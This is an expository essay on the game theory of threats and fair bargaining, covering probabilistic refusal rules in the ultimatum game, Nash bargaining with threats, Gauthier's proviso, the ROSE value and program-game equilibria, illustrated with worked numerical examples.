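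Arbital's formula also gives the proposer a much weaker incentive to offer an even split than a policy of always refusing unfair offers. If he offers $4 instead of $5, he loses $5 when the responder always refuses, but only about a cent on average when she uses the formula. That loss may not be enough to deter him if he can't tell responders apart.

Suppose one responder in ten takes whatever she is offered and the other nine use the formula. If the proposer offers everyone $1, he averages 0.1 × $9 + 0.9 × $4.97, or about $5.37, more than he would get by being fair. To remove his profit, the other nine would have to accept the $1 offer less than 50.6% of the time. If three responders in ten take anything, the rest would have to accept it less than 36.5% of the time. If more than five in nine take anything, the others can't deter him even by always refusing.

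### From Yudkowsky's workshop to Samin's threats

Yudkowsky published an early version of the idea in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He considered two agents who play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's source code. In each round, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

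Four rounds of mutual cooperation give the agents 12 each, and four rounds of mutual defection give them 8 each. Suppose the second agent will cooperate in only three rounds, and only if the first cooperates in all four. If the first agent accepts, she gets 9 and the second gets 14. She would do better by 1 than with constant defection, but Yudkowsky thought it obvious that she should refuse. Otherwise everyone who read her code would offer her the same terms.

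Her choice is harder if the second agent sincerely believes that 11 for her and 13 for him is fair. If she accepts that split, she gives others a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. But she can safely agree to 10 for her and 11 for him, since he would have got 12 by accepting her view of what is fair. Yudkowsky's principle was to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would in a fair one.

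A reader of the 2013 post suggested adding chance, with the first agent accepting the 11–13 split with a probability of 80% and otherwise defecting throughout. The second agent would then average 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as under the first agent's idea of fairness, while she would average 10.4. When someone pointed out that he would lose nothing by demanding that split, the reader replied that she could accept slightly less often.

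Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful solution in the same discussion. Each agent gets what the other thinks is fair for it, here 11 for the first and 12 for the second. Both prefer this to Yudkowsky's 10 and 11. But each agent's idea of fairness affects only the other's payoff, so an agent can be as harsh as it likes without lowering its own. One reader imagined "pirates", who maximize their own payoffs but break ties by choosing whatever is worst for the other side. Pirates would have no reason to hold back under Armstrong's solution, though even a tiny penalty for harshness would give them a reason.

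Arbital had set out the rule in its present form by 2016. Yudkowsky later used it in his novel *planecrash*, where children learn to divide twelve sweets. A child offered five instead of six accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7. *Probabilistic Negotiation* reports that the children's teachers insist this isn't retaliation, because the other child may have made an honest mistake. In 2024 Mikhail Samin extended the rule to threats and to other games.

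### A rule for any demand

Suppose that a demand gains the person making it *d* if the target concedes and costs him *c* if she refuses, both compared with what he would get without making it. If her concession probability is *p*, he gains *p·d* − (1 − *p*)·*c* on average. The demand doesn't pay if

*p* < *c*/(*c* + *d*)

In the ultimatum game, the proposer could get *F* by making a fair offer. An unfair offer gains him *K* − *F* if the responder accepts and costs him *F* if she refuses. Substituting these for *d* and *c* gives *F*/*K*, as before.

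Samin's example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If neither swerves, both get −100. Samin supposes that the fair solution is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 2 to each driver on average.

If one driver commits to going straight, he gains 3 compared with the coin toss if the other driver swerves and loses 102 if they crash. So she can swerve with any probability below 102/105, about 97.1%, and he will still average less than he would from the coin toss. At Samin's figure of 97%, he averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, slightly less than the coin toss's 2.

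She averages −3.97 against a driver who goes straight anyway. That is worse than the −1 she would get by always swerving, but much better than the −100 she would get by never swerving. If she could not influence such drivers, she would do best to swerve every time.

The formula gives very different limits for some of the other demands in this report:

| Demand | Gain if the target concedes (*d*) | Cost if she refuses (*c*) | Concession probability must be below |
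|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| Chicken | 3 | 102 | 97.1% |
| Stock-market virus | $100 million | $150 million | 60% |
| $9 out of $10 | $4 | $5 | 55.6% |
| Robbery | $10 | $5 | 33.3% |
| Robbery, if the harm costs the robber 10 cents | $10 | $0.10 | 1% |

The target can almost always give in to a threat that would ruin the threatener if he carried it out, since even a small chance of refusal makes the threat not worth making. But if carrying it out would barely hurt him, she has to refuse almost every time. "Never give in" is the right rule only in the limiting case where carrying out the threat would not hurt him at all. If he would benefit from doing the harm, he is giving a warning, and she cannot remove his reason to do it by changing how often she gives in.

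A proposer can use the same rule against a greedy responder. If she will accept nothing less than $9, he can offer $9 with a probability just under 55.6% and otherwise make an offer she will refuse. She then averages slightly less than the $5 she would get by accepting a fair split. If a CDT proposer instead gives her $9 every time, she profits from demanding it.

Schelling had derived a matching formula from the threatener's side in 1960. Suppose someone would gain 1 by defying a threat if the threatener did nothing, and would lose *X* if he carried out the threat. He can deter her by making sure he will carry it out with a probability just above 1/(1 + *X*). Schelling called this a "fractional threat". The probability is the same as the smallest refusal probability that deters a demand with *d* = 1 and *c* = *X*.

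He gave a reason to keep that probability as low as possible. The threatener loses nothing if the threat succeeds, but may have to carry it out if it fails, perhaps because the other side misunderstood it. A responder has the same reason to refuse no more often than she needs to, whether or not her refusal counts as a threat.

### What randomising changes for a target of blackmail

The harm to the target doesn't appear in the formula because the threatener considers only his own payoffs when deciding whether to make a demand. The harm matters if he makes the demand by mistake, because a target who sometimes concedes can then do much better than one who never does.

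In the Mechanical Blackmail example with an error rate of 0.11%, refusing cost the target $1,100 on average and paying cost her $1,000. Suppose instead that she pays with 90% probability. A blackmailer who knows this expects to lose about $99,100 by running his program, so he leaves her alone. If he has a 0.11% chance of mistaking her for someone who always pays, she receives a letter with that probability and then loses $100,900 on average. Her policy therefore costs her about $111 overall, much less than always paying or always refusing.

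She could reduce her losses further by paying 99.8% of the time, which would still make blackmail unprofitable if he knew the exact figure. But he would need to tell her apart from someone who always pays. If she pays 90% of the time instead, she loses more when he blackmails her by mistake, but he can more easily see that she isn't worth blackmailing.

Randomising helps much less in the robbery. Suppose that a robber who predicts poorly approaches 30% of the people whose policies should deter him. A target who concedes 30% of the time loses $73 on average when he approaches her, or $21.90 after accounting for the chance that he doesn't. She would lose $30 on average by always refusing, but only $9 by always paying.

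### When both sides are sincere

The rule makes it unprofitable to ask for too much, so a proposer who wants only money and knows the responder's policy will make a fair offer. Most refusals should therefore come from mistakes or honest disagreements. If a proposer sincerely believes he deserves $6, the deal fails about one time in six, which wastes $1.68 of the $10 on average. If he believes he deserves $9, the average waste is $4.48.

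In an example from Arbital, two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Over every three rounds, one thinks he should get 7, while the other thinks 6 each is fair. If they can't agree, they get 3 each. Compared with getting 6, he gains 1 if she concedes to his demand and loses 3 if she refuses, so she must concede less than 75% of the time to leave him worse off on average. At 74%, he averages 5.96 and she averages 3.74, compared with 6 each under the split she considers fair.

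Each side may think it deserves more than the other allows. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), which formalizes Yudkowsky's early version of the idea, describes two players who would get 1 each by always cooperating. Each believes that a fair outcome would be 1.1 for themselves and 0.8 for the other. To discourage proposals that give them less, each insists that for every unit they fall short of 1.1, the other must fall 0.1 below 0.8. The best outcome that meets both players' conditions gives each about 0.77. This is almost a quarter less than they would have got by cooperating, but close to the 0.8 that each thought the other deserved.

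Armstrong had earlier proved that a bargaining rule with certain attractive properties can't always capture all the available gains without giving people a reason to misrepresent what they want. Yudkowsky's rule is meant to remove that reason while wasting as little of the gains as possible.

People could lose fewer deals if their ideas of fairness converged, as the children's do in *planecrash* when they keep playing. But a reader of the 2013 post objected that an agent that adjusts its idea of fairness to match other people's is easy to exploit. A proposer who kept demanding $6 could gradually teach such a responder that $4 was fair. She can avoid this by ignoring his demands when she decides what is fair, but then they will keep losing one deal in six.

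### When the proposer can try again

The rule assumes that a refusal ends the bargaining. Suppose a responder accepts an offer of $1 half the time, slightly less often than Arbital's formula suggests. Offering $1 then earns the proposer only $4.50 on average. But if he can follow a refusal with a fair offer, he gets $9 half the time and $5 otherwise. He then averages $7, and she averages $3.

He can do even better if she judges each offer on its own. Suppose he starts at $1 and adds a dollar after each refusal until he reaches $5, and she accepts each offer with a probability just below *F*/*K*. They always reach a deal, and he averages about $8.33.

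Under the general form of the rule, if the proposer can still get $5 after a refusal, the refusal costs him nothing, so *c* is 0 and she should never accept an unfair first offer. If a refusal shrinks the pot to $8, which they then divide equally, it costs him $1. Offering her $1 of the original $10 would gain him $4 more than an equal split would, so she can accept that offer up to 20% of the time.

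Backward induction also gives a fair result in one game with a shrinking pot. In *The Ultimatum Game*, another forum post, the pot starts at $100 and shrinks by $2 whenever the responder refuses, after which the proposer makes a new offer. When $2 remains, he offers $1. When $4 remains, he has to offer $2, because she could get $1 by waiting. Working back to the start gives an opening offer of $50. This result depends on her refusing when she is indifferent between accepting and waiting, as she would be if he offered $1 with $4 in the pot. If she accepted whenever she was indifferent, the same reasoning would give an opening offer of $1.

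Samin suggests that a responder who faces repeated offers refuse the first unfair one outright and explain her policy. She can then bargain until the proposer reaches his best offer, and apply the odds only to that offer. This works if she can tell which offer is his last, but he has an incentive to pretend that an earlier one is.

A seller could refuse all further offers once she has turned one down, but she would then lose some honest deals. Suppose a buyer walks away from a bicycle, finds that the only other one in town has been sold, and comes back with a better price. She would miss that sale. But if she accepts second offers, every buyer has a reason to walk away and come back, even if he never meant to look elsewhere.

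### When the payoffs are unknown

To use the formula, the target has to know what the threatener would gain and lose. Samin advises her to refuse every time if she knows nothing about his payoffs. If she knows something about them, she can concede with a probability low enough that she is sure she isn't rewarding the threat.

Suppose a robber demands $10, and carrying out his threat would cost him either $5 or $500. To deter him, the target must give in less than 33.3% of the time if the cost is $5, or less than 98% of the time if it is $500. If she can't tell which is right, she has to stay below 33.3% to be sure of deterring him. She would then refuse a robber whose cost is $500 far more often than necessary, and suffer for it if he threatened her by mistake.

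The robber also has a reason to exaggerate his costs. If he convinces her that hurting her would cost him $500 when it would really cost $5, she may concede 97% of the time. He then gains about $9.55 on average by threatening her.

Ordinary bargaining has the same problem. In Arbital's used car example, the car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, so an equal split would give each a gain of $1,500. If the buyer offers $5,300, he would gain $2,700, and the seller should accept with a probability below 55.6%. But if he persuades her that the car is worth only $6,000 to him, she will think he would gain $700 when his fair share is $500, and she will accept up to 71.4% of the time. At that upper rate, he gains about $1,929 on average, more than the $1,500 he would get by telling the truth and splitting the gains equally.

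The buyer's other options matter too. Yudkowsky warned in 2013 that cutting the size of a deal won't discourage someone who can make up the difference elsewhere. If the buyer can find a similar car for $5,300, the seller's refusal costs him almost nothing. She can't make low offers unprofitable for him, however often she refuses, so she has to decide whether a $300 gain is better than keeping the car.

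## Is refusing an unfair split itself a threat?

In July 2026 a LessWrong contributor noticed that the advice to refuse unfair splits in the ultimatum game seems to contradict the advice never to make threats or give in to them. Both are popular on the forum. Suppose a proposer plans to keep $9 and offer the responder $1. He has nothing against her and only wants more money. Before he can speak, she tells him that if he offers less than $5, she'll make sure they both get nothing.

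The responder commits to refusing an unfair split, which would hurt both players, only because she expects the commitment to change the proposer's offer. The contributor compared her to a manipulative partner who says "do the dishes or I'll leave you". People say that to someone they expect to give in, and the usual advice is not to be someone who gives in. The same advice would seem to apply to the proposer.

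Her announcement has most of the marks of a threat. One is that if he offered $1 anyway, she would rather take it than refuse. *Credible Commitments* gives another, which is that someone who makes a threat loses something if it fails, whereas someone who makes a promise loses something if it succeeds. She loses nothing by her announcement if he offers $5, and up to $4 if he ignores it. The only doubtful mark is harm, because her refusal leaves him with nothing when he hoped for $9, but he would also have had nothing if they had never played.

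### Choosing a default

One reply to the objection was that we need a privileged default action so that we can define a threat as a departure from it, but the person who suggested this didn't know of a solid formal account. The ultimatum game has at least three plausible defaults, and they give three different answers. In each payoff pair, the proposer's payoff comes first.

| Default | Her demand for $5 | His demand for $9 |
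|---|---|---|
| They never play: 0, 0 | No threat: if he agrees, he gains $5 | No threat: if she agrees, she gains $1 |
| He offers $1 and she takes it: 9, 1 | Threat: if he agrees, he loses $4 | No threat: she gets what she expected |
| They split evenly: 5, 5 | No threat: he gets what he expected | Threat: if she agrees, she loses $4 |

Under the first default, neither player is threatening the other. But demanding $9 wouldn't make her threatening either, so this default can't explain why she may insist on $5 and no more. The other two defaults distinguish between the players' demands, but only because each starts from the split that one player wants.

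We can't determine which default is right from the payoffs alone. Suppose a highwayman stops a merchant carrying silk worth $1,000. She can offer him a share, and he can accept it or burn all the silk. He says he will burn it if she offers less than half. From that point on, this is the ultimatum game with a larger sum, and he is making the same demand as a responder who rejects anything less than half. But the merchant had the $1,000 in silk before he appeared, whereas the proposer in the ultimatum game had nothing until an experimenter provided $10. If the merchant gave half of her remaining silk to each highwayman she met, she would have $125 worth left after the third.

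### Fairness, legitimacy and giving up the slogan

Another reply was that the responder may insist on a fair share, and that the standard of fairness has to come from outside the game. Suppose Alice suggests that she and Bob divide some apples equally. Bob objects that an apple is worth two units to him and only one to her. He may be hungrier, or he may have just doubled all the numbers he assigns to outcomes, which wouldn't change any choice he makes. We can't tell which from the numbers alone, so we can't use them alone to determine what an equal division would be.

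Differences in effort can also make it unclear which split is fair. In one of the children's games in *planecrash*, two children solve a puzzle together and receive twelve sweets, but one may have to work harder. Suppose the work costs one child the equivalent of three sweets and the other the equivalent of one. The children in the novel say how hard they worked and divide the sweets in proportion, which here gives nine and three. They could instead repay each child's effort and share the remaining eight equally, which gives seven and five. Or they could ignore effort and take six each, so that nobody gains by exaggerating how hard they worked. If the child who worked harder insists on seven, she is asking for her fair share by the second standard but one sweet more than her share by the third.

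A third reply was that a "threat" is a consequence that the culture considers illegitimate. Hitting a stranger to get his money is illegitimate, but calling the police about a burglar isn't. If the culture favors even splits, the responder can refuse $4 without making a threat, but refusing $8 is a threat. This definition fits how people use the word. Its proponent admitted that it is hard to say which consequences are legitimate, and suggested that they are the ones that make society a better place to live.

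That may be good ethics, but it doesn't help much with prediction. Two agents may share no culture, and a threatener who reads his target's policy wants to know whether she will give in, not whether his demand is legitimate.

The simplest reply was to drop the slogan and accept that some threats are rational. If a proposer will offer $8 to anyone who insists on it and $2 to everyone else, the responder should insist on $8. A proposer who meets such a responder shouldn't always refuse to offer more than $5, because then he gets nothing. He can follow the formula for unfair demands and offer her $8 slightly less than 5/8 of the time, which earns him almost $1.25 on average without rewarding her for insisting.

 

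This seems right, but the formula depends on what the person using it considers fair. If the proposer believes that $3 is a fair share for the responder, he will consider her demand for $5 unfair, just as he would a demand for $8, and will accept the $5 demand less than three times in five.

The responder might also deny that she is threatening anyone. If unfairness disgusts her so much that she would rather have nothing than $1, she is only giving a warning. But if she cultivated the disgust to get better offers, she has done what the robber did when he cultivated a taste for cruelty.

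### Deterrence

People who ignore threats usually still want to deter attacks, and a deterrent is also a plan to do harm that hurts the person who carries it out. A robber may say he will blow up a bank's vault unless the bank pays him. The bank may rig the same vault to destroy the money if anyone breaks in. Most people would call the robber's plan extortion and the bank's plan deterrence, because the money belongs to the bank.

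The two sides often disagree about ownership. Suppose two countries claim an island worth 10 to each, and a war would cost each of them 50. The country with a garrison there says it will fight if the other lands troops. The other says it will fight unless the garrison leaves. Both are prepared to lose 50 over something worth 10. If the default is that the garrison stays, the first country is deterring an attack and the second is extorting an island. If the garrison arrived last year and the default is the situation before it arrived, the roles are reversed. If each country uses the default that favors it and follows the advice to keep its deterrents and ignore threats, they go to war.

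Even withholding a gift can become a threat in this way. In discussing how to compel North Korea to give up its nuclear programme, *Credible Commitments* counts cutting off economic aid as a possible punishment. That makes sense if North Korea can expect the aid to continue. If the donor decides each year whether to give aid, an offer of another year's aid looks more like a promise.

### Blowing up a deal

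Stuart Armstrong's *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* compares extortion with brinkmanship. An extorter says he will hurt the target unless the target gives him something. Someone who practises brinkmanship says he will wreck a deal that both sides want unless he gets better terms. Armstrong had argued before that only the default point separates extortion from an offer to trade. Here he adds that the default affects how onlookers react.

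Suppose a robber demands $10 from each of twenty shopkeepers, and hurting one of them costs him $5. If one refuses and he carries out his threat, the other nineteen see that he is serious and pay him $190 in total. He may even hope that somebody refuses. A shopkeeper who is known never to pay therefore gets less protection from her reputation than she would if nobody were watching.

Now suppose a responder is known for refusing any offer below $9. If the other nineteen proposers can choose their partners, they will go to someone who accepts $5, so refusing one offer doesn't help her with the rest.

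Armstrong works through the cases according to how many people there are on each side:

| | One target or partner | Many targets or partners |
|---|---|---|
| One threatener | Extortion and brinkmanship are much the same, as in the Cold War, and no policy is clearly best | Extortion works and brinkmanship doesn't |
| Many threateners | The target should resist both, like a government that faces many terrorist groups | Extortion may or may not work, and brinkmanship doesn't |

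A reader objected that Walmart had done well by buying only from suppliers who cut their prices as low as they could. The reply was that this is closer to extortion, because a small supplier who can't sell to the dominant buyer goes out of business. Suppose investigating a supplier costs Walmart $1, and no supplier will sell for less than $10. A supplier that Walmart has already investigated asks for $10.50. If Walmart refuses, it must spend at least $11 elsewhere, losing at least 50 cents, but other suppliers learn to ask for less.

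So the distinction depends on whether people can avoid the person making demands. In a one-off ultimatum game, neither player can look for another partner and nobody else is watching. That puts the responder in the top left cell of the table, where Armstrong finds no real difference between the two.

### What Nash's theory pays for the power to hurt

Bargaining theorists start with a disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree. In John Nash's solution, the players choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over that point. Nash's 1950 paper *Two-Person Cooperative Games* derives a solution in two ways, from axioms and from a model of the negotiations.

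If two people have $10 to divide and both get nothing without a deal, the product of their gains is 5 × 5 = 25 for an even split, but only 21 if one gets $7 and the other $3. Doubling one player's utilities doubles every product and leaves the best split unchanged, so players can't get a larger share by changing their units. Given a disagreement point, which is what each player gets without a deal, the theory can produce a split without comparing one player's utility with the other's.

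Nash (1953), in a later version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to cases where the players can make threats. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe the result as a two-stage game. In the first stage, each player independently chooses what to do if they fail to agree. These choices set the disagreement point, and in the second stage the players receive the Nash solution relative to it.

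Suppose the first player can smash the second player's window, which would cost him $1 and her $5. If he threatens to do this, the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−1, −5). An even split now leaves him 6 and her 10 above that point, for a product of 60. A 7:3 split leaves each of them 8 above it, for the maximum product of 64, so the threat gains him $2 without being carried out.

She may be able to threaten him too. Suppose she can let down his tyres, which would cost her $1 and him $2. The shares of the $10, with his first, are then:

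| | She threatens nothing | She threatens his tyres |
|---|---|---|
| He threatens nothing | 5, 5 | 4.50, 5.50 |
| He threatens her window | 7, 3 | 6.50, 3.50 |

Each player does better by making the threat, whatever the other does, so they end up with 6.50 and 3.50. When the players can pay each other freely, a threat is worth half the difference between the harm it would do to the other player and the harm it would do to the threatener.

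Nash's theory can give startling results. In the original robbery, the robber would do $100 worth of harm at a cost of $5 to himself, and there is nothing to divide. Under Nash's theory he gets $47.50, nearly five times what he asked for. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a forum post, describes the same problem with the CoCo value, a closely related rule for players who can pay each other. Under that rule, someone who acquires a costless way to do $1,000 worth of harm can demand $500 for not using it. Everyone therefore has a reason to develop more harmful weapons, even if nobody ever uses them.

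Nash's theory treats a responder who refuses a bad split the same way as a vandal who breaks a window, because both are choosing what happens if there is no deal. The responder gets $5 because her refusal would deprive both sides of the same opportunity. The vandal gets $7 because breaking the window would hurt the other person more than it would hurt him.

The theory also assumes that the players will carry out their threats if the talks fail. Abreu and Pearce studied a setting where this is less of a problem, in which two impatient players interact in every period while they bargain and can sign a binding contract at any time. Without further assumptions, almost any efficient division can be an equilibrium. Abreu and Pearce added a small chance that each player is a stubborn type who follows a fixed strategy, which a rational player may imitate. As that chance approaches zero, the players'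 expected payoffs approach those in Nash's theory with threats.

In the example without the tyres, the first player would demand $7 in every period and keep breaking windows until he got it. If the second player accepts, she gets $3 instead of −$5, so each period of delay costs her $8. If she holds out for more than $3, she is offering him less than $7, so each period of delay costs him less than $8. She loses more by waiting, so she gives in first. Abreu and Pearce's *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* gives a further argument for Nash's solution, and again finds that threats are much easier to enforce when play continues over time.

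### Gauthier's proviso

Gauthier wanted to keep this kind of power out of bargaining. In *Morals by Agreement*, he required bargainers to start from a point that satisfies what he called the Lockean proviso. Roughly, a person may not make others worse off except to avoid becoming worse off himself. "Worse off" here means worse off than each would have been without the other.

The proviso rules out the threat to the window, because the second player would have had an unbroken window if the first had never existed. The disagreement point returns to (0, 0), and the players split the $10 evenly. The proviso also rules out the robber's threat and the highwayman's. But it allows the responder to refuse a bad split, because her refusal leaves the proposer with what he would have had without her.

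So the proviso distinguishes the responder from the highwayman, which comparing the payoffs after their demands could not do. But it doesn't determine how much she should ask for. If she insists on $9, a refusal still leaves the proposer at 0, so she does him no harm by this standard, and the same is true of him if he insists on $9.

Gauthier gave two reasons for excluding threats. The first was that a threatener wouldn't carry out a threat if doing so would hurt him. This was an odd claim in 1986, when he thought rational people could bind themselves to such acts, but it fits the view he reached in 1994. The second was that threats are bad for both sides, so rational people would agree in advance not to make them.

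An agreement to ban threats may be hard to get. In the example with the window and the tyres, the first player receives $6.50 with threats and $5 without them. If talks fail and both players carry out their threats, he loses $3. He would prefer a ban only if he expected talks to fail more than one time in three. A player with stronger threats and more confidence in the negotiations has no reason to agree to a ban.

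The comparison with being alone also leads to strange results. Suppose a strong man and a weak man are stranded on an island that produces ten units of fruit. The strong man takes it all and beats the weak man until the weak man grows five more. The strong man then offers to stop the beatings if the weak man will work willingly. Under the proviso, the weak man should reject those terms and bargain as though the beatings had never happened. But suppose the strong man would have had twenty units alone, because the weak man's presence damages the crop. With fifteen, the strong man is still worse off than he would have been alone, so the proviso may allow the beatings.

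The weak man can commit to rejecting any deal that violates the proviso, but the strong man can also commit to rejecting any deal that respects it. Gauthier needed to explain why both should honor the weak man's commitment and not the strong man's. He conceded that people with superior technology could often violate the proviso, and that the weaker side might then have to accept this.

### A rule built to resist threats

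*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* proposes a different starting point, in which each player's fallback must be the best reply to the other's if talks fail. The first player wouldn't break the window, because that would cost him $1, so the disagreement point is (0, 0) again. According to the post, a game may have many such fallbacks. In one equilibrium of the ultimatum game, the proposer offers $1 to a responder who accepts any offer. In another, he offers $5 to a responder who refuses anything less. Neither equilibrium leaves anything to bargain over, so the rule can produce a 9:1 or a 5:5 split.

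A reader replied that an agent who chooses whole policies might really do harm after talks fail, not just bluff, because that policy gets it a better deal when talks succeed. The reader also pointed out that players would have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining, so that doing harm became their best reply.

The same writer later proposed the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value. It starts from the requirement that giving players ways to destroy each other's payoffs without loss to themselves should not change the bargain. For two players who can pay each other, it works as follows.

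A coin toss decides who has the initiative. That player chooses an action, and then pays the other just enough to respond in the way that produces the largest total for the two of them. For any action, the surplus he can extract is that total minus the most she could have got by looking after herself. Let *S*₁ be the largest surplus the first player can extract, *S*₂ the largest the second can extract, and *M* the largest total they could achieve together. With the initiative, the first player gets *S*₁. Without it, he gets *M* − *S*₂. His ROSE value is the average:

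(*M* + *S*₁ − *S*₂)/2

Suppose the robber's only options are to harm his target whatever she does, or to leave her alone. If he harms her, their total payoff is −105 and the best she can do is −100, so he extracts −5. If he leaves her alone, he extracts 0. She can't extract anything from him either, and *M* is 0, so both get 0. Harming her doesn't help him because it reduces the total by at least as much as it reduces what he has to leave her.

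The rule is simpler when two people must agree on how to divide a fixed sum. It finds the most each person could ask for without pushing the other below the disagreement point, then picks the midpoint between those two outcomes. With $10 to divide, each could ask for all $10, so the split is 5:5. Moving the disagreement point to (−1, −5) doesn't change the split, because neither can ask for more than $10. But if the first player could get $2 elsewhere, the second could ask for at most $8, and the split would be 6:4.

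However, the robber's usual threat is conditional, and the ROSE value is less resistant to conditional threats. Suppose his target's wallet holds $10, and he can commit to harming her only if she keeps it. Her best response is to hand it over, which leaves her at −$10 and their total at $0. He can extract $10, so his ROSE value is $5. It stays at $5 if he threatens $1,000 worth of harm, whereas Nash's theory would give him $497.50. If the wallet held $90, his ROSE value would be $45. He still gains from threatening, but his gain depends on how much he can take, not on how much harm he could do.

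The responder's refusal is conditional too. If she went first, she could insist on nearly all of the $10, and if the proposer went first, the proposer could offer her nearly nothing. Each is equally likely to go first, so they end up with $5 each, and the rule works whether or not her demand counts as a threat.

One reader asked how a baker could make a living under this rule. Once the baker has made a loaf, he can either give it to a customer or throw it away. He gains nothing by throwing it away, so she only has to pay him a cent. The bicycle sale has the same problem. Suppose the seller chooses between handing over the bicycle and keeping it, while the passer-by can only pay. The bicycle is worth $20 to her and she would accept anything above that, so the ROSE value gives him the whole $20 gain. If instead they both name a price and trade only if the prices match, they split the gain and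 he pays $30. The bicycle is worth the same to each of them in both versions, but in the first her refusal to sell for $21 is a threat she would have no reason to carry out, while in the second it is an ordinary part of haggling.

### Where the asymmetry comes from

Here is how the rules divide $10 when only the first player can make a threat, to break the other's window:

| Rule | Split | What it takes as its starting point |
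|---|---|---|
| Nash with threats | 7:3 | Whatever the players threaten to do |
| Gauthier's proviso | 5:5 | What each would have had without the other |
| Best-reply fallbacks | 5:5 | What each would do in their own interest if talks failed |
| ROSE value | 5:5 | What each would do in their own interest, with a coin toss for the initiative |

Nash's theory comes closest to using payoffs alone, and it treats the power to hurt as one more source of bargaining power. Each of the other rules reduces or removes the reward for that power by adding a view about where bargaining should begin. None of them derives the difference between threats and trades from the payoffs.

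The example of the merchant's silk shows why this is hard to avoid. Once the highwayman has stopped her, a rule that considers only what can still happen must treat him exactly like the responder in an ultimatum game. We can add his earlier decision to the game, so that the merchant has $1,000 if he stays at home. The two games then have different payoffs, but we still have to choose his staying at home as the baseline. That baseline condemns the highwayman, but it doesn't settle how the proposer and responder should divide their $10, because both would have had nothing if they had stayed at home.

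## Can a threatener gain by committing first?

A target who always refuses to pay relies on robbers learning this and leaving her alone. A robber can use the same strategy by threatening everyone and always carrying out his threats, whatever he learns about his targets. A target who learns of his policy then does better to pay.

Each of them is using an unresponsive strategy, which stays the same whatever the other's strategy is. Each keeps their own strategy fixed so that the other will adapt to it. Any reason she has for ignoring his strategy seems to give him a reason for ignoring hers.

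### Who adapts to whom?

In the original robbery, the robber demands $10, threatens to do $100 worth of harm, and loses $5 if he carries out the threat. Suppose each party can read the other's strategy before either acts, as if it were a computer program.

The robber can threaten everyone and harm all who refuse, or he can read each target's strategy and threaten only those who would pay him. The target can always refuse, or she can read the robber's strategy, pay him if he threatens everyone, and refuse him otherwise. With the robber's payoff first, the results are:

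| | Target always refuses | Target pays only robbers who threaten everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Robber threatens everyone | −5, −100 | 10, −10 |
| Robber threatens only those who would pay him | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the target always refuses, the threatener does best to read her strategy and make no threat, and she can't do better than losing nothing. If he instead threatens everyone, she does best to read his strategy and pay, and he can't get more than $10. Both pairs of strategies are Nash equilibria.

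If both read, he stays at home, because he can see that she would refuse a robber like him. But he can also see that she would pay him if he stopped reading and threatened everyone, so he has a reason to do so. If neither reads, he does the harm, and both are worse off than if they had never met.

The two arguments are similar, but the stakes differ. Suppose each party must decide whether to commit without knowing whether the other already has. The robber gains $10 if he commits first, loses $5 if he commits after the target, and gets nothing if he waits. He should therefore commit if his chance of being first is greater than one in three.

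If the target commits to refusing, she loses nothing if she is first and $100 if the robber has already committed. If she waits, he will commit and she will pay $10. She should therefore commit only if she has more than a 90% chance of being first. In the Mechanical Blackmail, where a refusal costs both sides $1,000,000 and the demand is for $1,000, each side would need to be more than 99.9% sure of being first. A robber who risks little can reasonably commit when he is much less sure than that.

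### Almost any outcome can be an equilibrium

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies games in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. In a well-known example, McAfee's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different program, even though they play only once.

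Threats can work in the same way. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain a wide range of outcomes as equilibria. Roughly, an outcome qualifies if each player gets at least as much as she could get if the other player did everything possible to minimise her payoff. In 2010 Adam Kalai and three co-authors proved a similar result for two players who can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments, and it also covers outcomes that the players reach by randomising together. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, after older results about repeated games.

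In the robbery, the robber can hold the target's payoff down to −100 by harming her whatever she does, and she can hold his down to 0 by keeping her money. So any possible result that leaves him with at least 0 and her with at least −100 can be an equilibrium, including the one where he leaves her alone and the one where she pays.

In one equilibrium, she pays and he still harms her half the time, leaving him with $7.50 and her with −$60. His program harms her for certain if she submits any program except the one he wants, so she can't gain by changing hers. Her program pays only if he submits the agreed program, so he can't gain by changing his.

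The folk theorems show which equilibria programs can sustain, but not which of them the players will reach. This problem isn't unique to functional decision theory (FDT). DiGiovanni (2023) points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that a CDT agent can submit such a program too. The programs read each other, so they influence each other causally.

### Reasoning as if one moved first

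Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, calls it defective to judge a strategy by how well it would do if the other player had foreseen it, because players who think this way act as if they were choosing first when they aren't. In a game of chicken, each driver reasons that if he drives straight on, the other will have foreseen it and will swerve, so both drive straight on and crash.

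Gibbard traces the mistake to a conditional with two readings. A driver may think that only one action is rational, that he will take it, and that the other driver knows what it is. He can then accept that *if he is going to drive straight on, the other driver expects it*. But he can't conclude that *if he were to drive straight on, the other driver would have expected it*. Swerving may be the rational action, in which case the other driver expects him to swerve.

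Gibbard compares this with someone good at arithmetic who has won prizes of $58 and $67 and can collect them only by picking the right total from a list. He can be confident that if he is going to conclude that the total is $130, then it is $130. That gives him no reason to tick $130, even though he would like the extra $5.

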